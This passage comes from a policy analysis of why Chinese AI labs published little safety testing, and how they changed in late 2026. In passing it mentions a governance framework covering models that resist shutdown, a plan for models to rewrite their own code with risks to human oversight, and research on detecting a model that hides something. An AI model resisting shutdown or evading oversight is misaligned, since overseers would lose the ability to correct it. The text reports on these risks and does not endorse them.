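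A sample of published texts cannot show what share of Chinese scientists or officials worry about these risks. Scientists who fear loss of control are more likely to write about AI risk, and officials may leave the subject out because their ministry has no agreed position on it. Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) reports that some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks in conversation, so published texts may understate how worried some insiders are.

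Counting the texts that mention a risk also gives one sentence the same weight as a whole essay, and a professor's article the same weight as a government document. Version 3.0 of TC260's governance framework, which discusses models that resist shutdown, may influence companies more than dozens of articles. The review is therefore good evidence of a difference in what the two groups write about, but only indirect evidence of what developers do.

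### Limited computing power

Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions make AI less safe because labs with few resources are more likely to cut corners on testing. Chinese labs do have a shortage of advanced chips. Practitioners at the conference said Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's chips, which companies access through partners abroad. Engineers also have less time for other work because they have to adapt models to Chinese chips.

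But many evaluations need little computing power compared with training. If a model makes ten attempts at each of 300 tasks and uses two million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt, the test uses six billion tokens, which would cost $6,000 at $1 per million. A study of whether a model helps people plan a biological attack would cost much more, but mostly because of the experts and participants.

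A chip shortage is also a poor explanation for the differences between companies. ByteDance is far larger than Moonshot, but its 2025 technical report, unlike Moonshot's, contained no safety results. The people making the argument also stand to benefit from it. The request Graylin heard most often was for the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists.

### Distance from the frontier

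A developer whose model is six months behind the best may assume that someone else would already have found out if models at its level were dangerous. Zhipu reasoned somewhat like this in 2025 when it explained why it had not published its plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shanghai AI Laboratory's green ratings for cyberattacks, from the same month as Zhipu's explanation, would have reassured such a developer.

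Severe risks may also seem remote for reasons unrelated to the capability gap. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that many people in China see warnings of an AI doomsday as distant and Western. It suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. Graylin found that Chinese labs define AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" and consider it one long-term goal among several. People who see AGI this way may have less reason to prepare for a sudden loss of control.

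Having less capable models is a weak excuse for having no safety framework, because a framework is supposed to be in place before models become dangerous. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, when its models were much weaker than the Chinese models of 2025.

### Little commercial reward

According to Graylin, chatbots and other text services earn Chinese developers little money at home. That leaves them little to spend on optional safety work and few paying customers who might ask for it. Publishing an unflattering result can also harm a company, since critics abroad may quote its figures against it, as they have quoted CAISI's.

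This evidence is indirect because it concerns what companies earn, not how customers react to a system card. It also suggests that publishing safety results will become more worthwhile as foreign sales grow. Graylin reports that foreign customers account for a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue, and a European bank choosing between two models has more reason to want safety results than someone using a free chatbot.

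### Private testing

Companies may have done more testing than they have published. Lee cites a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks internally without releasing the results. Zhipu's policy of reporting unacceptable risks to a regulator would also make little sense without some testing.

Private testing would mean that Chinese developers' safety practices are better than their public record suggests. It would not explain why they publish less, since Western developers also test privately before they publish. A foreign company deciding whether to host a model also cannot use results it has not seen.

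### The Chinese reply to Western criticism

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders said in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* that Chinese companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and should not be judged by Western standards. Developers stressed that safety depends on cultural context.

SemiAnalysis looked for published results, so a company may spend months preparing thousands of test questions for the regulator and still count as having disclosed nothing. Views on what a chatbot should say about religion or history also differ between countries.

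Unlike some other risks, cyberattacks and biological weapons do harm that depends very little on the victims' culture. Chinese institutions, including TC260 and CAICT, have accepted much of the Western list of dangers.

#### Distrust of American warnings

A second objection concerns the motives of the people giving the warnings. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". Experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

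Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official replies focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei had described China and hardly discussed slowing down. In the wider technology and policy community, they found scepticism about his motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible, but no general rejection of the idea.

The anger extends to people who build the models. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek that makes models run fast on chips. Liu expects AI to match his work within a year, but he keeps going because he believes other companies would build the same systems without him. He is more afraid that a few companies will control the most advanced AI, and he compared Anthropic having sole control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. To prevent such control,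 he proposes making the best models cheap and open.

The post went viral, and most of the online comments were supportive. DeepSeek had not endorsed it or asked Liu to take it down. Zhang thinks that political analysts in Beijing look for business interests behind American statements and underestimate how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. She writes that Chinese technologists used to assume that they and their American colleagues wanted much the same thing, and are furious to learn that some of those colleagues see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

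Such distrust could lead a developer to dismiss dangerous-capability testing as part of an American campaign. But it cannot have caused most of the lack of published safety work that SemiAnalysis found, which began years before Amodei's essay. One popular post is also weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think. Liu does worry about the risks of AI, but his concern is who will control it, whereas American safety frameworks mostly address misuse and loss of control.

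Many of the Chinese replies are about the pace of development, which is a separate question from testing. On 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao also wanted regulation to focus on making AI systems trustworthy. A developer could hold both views and still publish a cyber evaluation with every model.

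### What company leaders say

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has spoken about the risks more openly than most. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, he wrote that the more capable a model is, the more solid its safety constraints must be. The letter, as described by 凤凰网科技, sets out a two-year plan with four parts: long tasks, teams of agents, self-training and safety. For safety, Zhipu plans to spend on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its decisions.

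That is a large promise, and such research could eventually help developers find out whether a model is hiding something. But it commits Zhipu only to research, not to testing its next model or publishing the results. In the part on self-training, Tang wants models to rewrite their own code inside a secure sandbox, so that human engineers no longer limit how fast the models improve. The constraints he calls for would therefore have to keep up with this faster improvement.

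*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and said it would create new risks for human oversight. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports his argument that security comes from openness, not barriers. About a month later, Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which suggests that Tang's principle allows exceptions.

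By contrast, SemiAnalysis found in October 2026 that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been publicly silent on safety. Less than two months later, DeepSeek published a safety framework, which Zhipu had not done by June 2026. Whether a founder speaks publicly about safety is therefore a poor guide to what the company does.

### The changes of autumn 2026 as a test

Between August and early December 2026, Zhipu delayed releasing its weights, Tencent and Moonshot limited their models' hacking skills, and Tencent issued a system card for Hy4. DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment and published its framework. An explanation for the earlier lack of published safety work should also help explain why these companies changed when they did.

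| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as compliance | Change after a new legal duty | New Chinese guidance, but no new duty to test for dangerous capabilities |
| Limited computing power | Change once companies have more chips | Most of the measures needed few chips |
| Distance from the frontier | Change as models become dangerous | Zhipu acted after a jump in hacking skills |
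| Little commercial reward | Change as customers begin to value safety | Foreign revenue grew, but its effect is unknown |
| Private testing | Publication of existing results | New tests and changes to training as well |
| Western standards do not fit | Distinctly Chinese measures | Measures much like Western ones |
| Distrust of American warnings | Fewer precautions as distrust grows | More precautions |

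Distance from the frontier explains when developers acted much better than it explains which company did what. Zhipu acted when GLM-5.3's hacking skills exceeded the company's expectations, but DeepSeek published its framework even though V4 Pro trailed the best models in every risk area that Concordia AI tested. The breach of Hugging Face in July may explain more, because it gave every developer, including those with less capable models, a concrete example of what AI agents could do.

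Compliance in the strict sense cannot explain the difference, because no Chinese law had begun to require these steps. Companies may instead have acted early because they expected rules. TC260 published its new guidance in September, and Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. A company that wanted to keep publishing its weights would then have had good reason to show that it could do so safely. DeepSeek may also have had European rules in mind. However, lab leaders at the July conference reported no government pressure to close their models. The idea that companies were anticipating rules is also hard to disprove, since almost any precaution could be a response to some future rule.

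Computing power explains little of the change. Zhipu's two-week wait required no extra chips, and Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through an ordinary API. Triolo expected more Chinese computing clusters to be available by the end of the year, so the shortage may have eased at the same time, but companies could have taken these steps without the added capacity.

The commercial explanation fits Tencent better than DeepSeek. Tencent sells Hy4 to offices and financial companies, whereas Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, so DeepSeek had less to gain from reassuring customers. Private testing could explain how Tencent published a long system card so soon after launch, but not why it filtered Hy4's training data.

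The events of the autumn count most heavily against the claim that Western standards do not fit. When Chinese companies did more safety work, they chose system cards, risk tiers, outside evaluators and staged access, all of which Western developers already used. Distrust is also a poor explanation for how companies treat their own models, because much of the new safety work came out within three months of the quarrel over Amodei's essay. It may still explain why Chinese developers would refuse to slow down together with American ones.

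The test covers only a few companies over about four months, and those companies may have copied one another. Only some of the nine developers are known to have made changes. Baidu, ByteDance, MiniMax and StepFun were under the same government, faced similar chip restrictions and read about the same incidents. If these four really changed nothing, the conditions that all Chinese developers share cannot fully explain the difference, and decisions inside each company must explain part of it.
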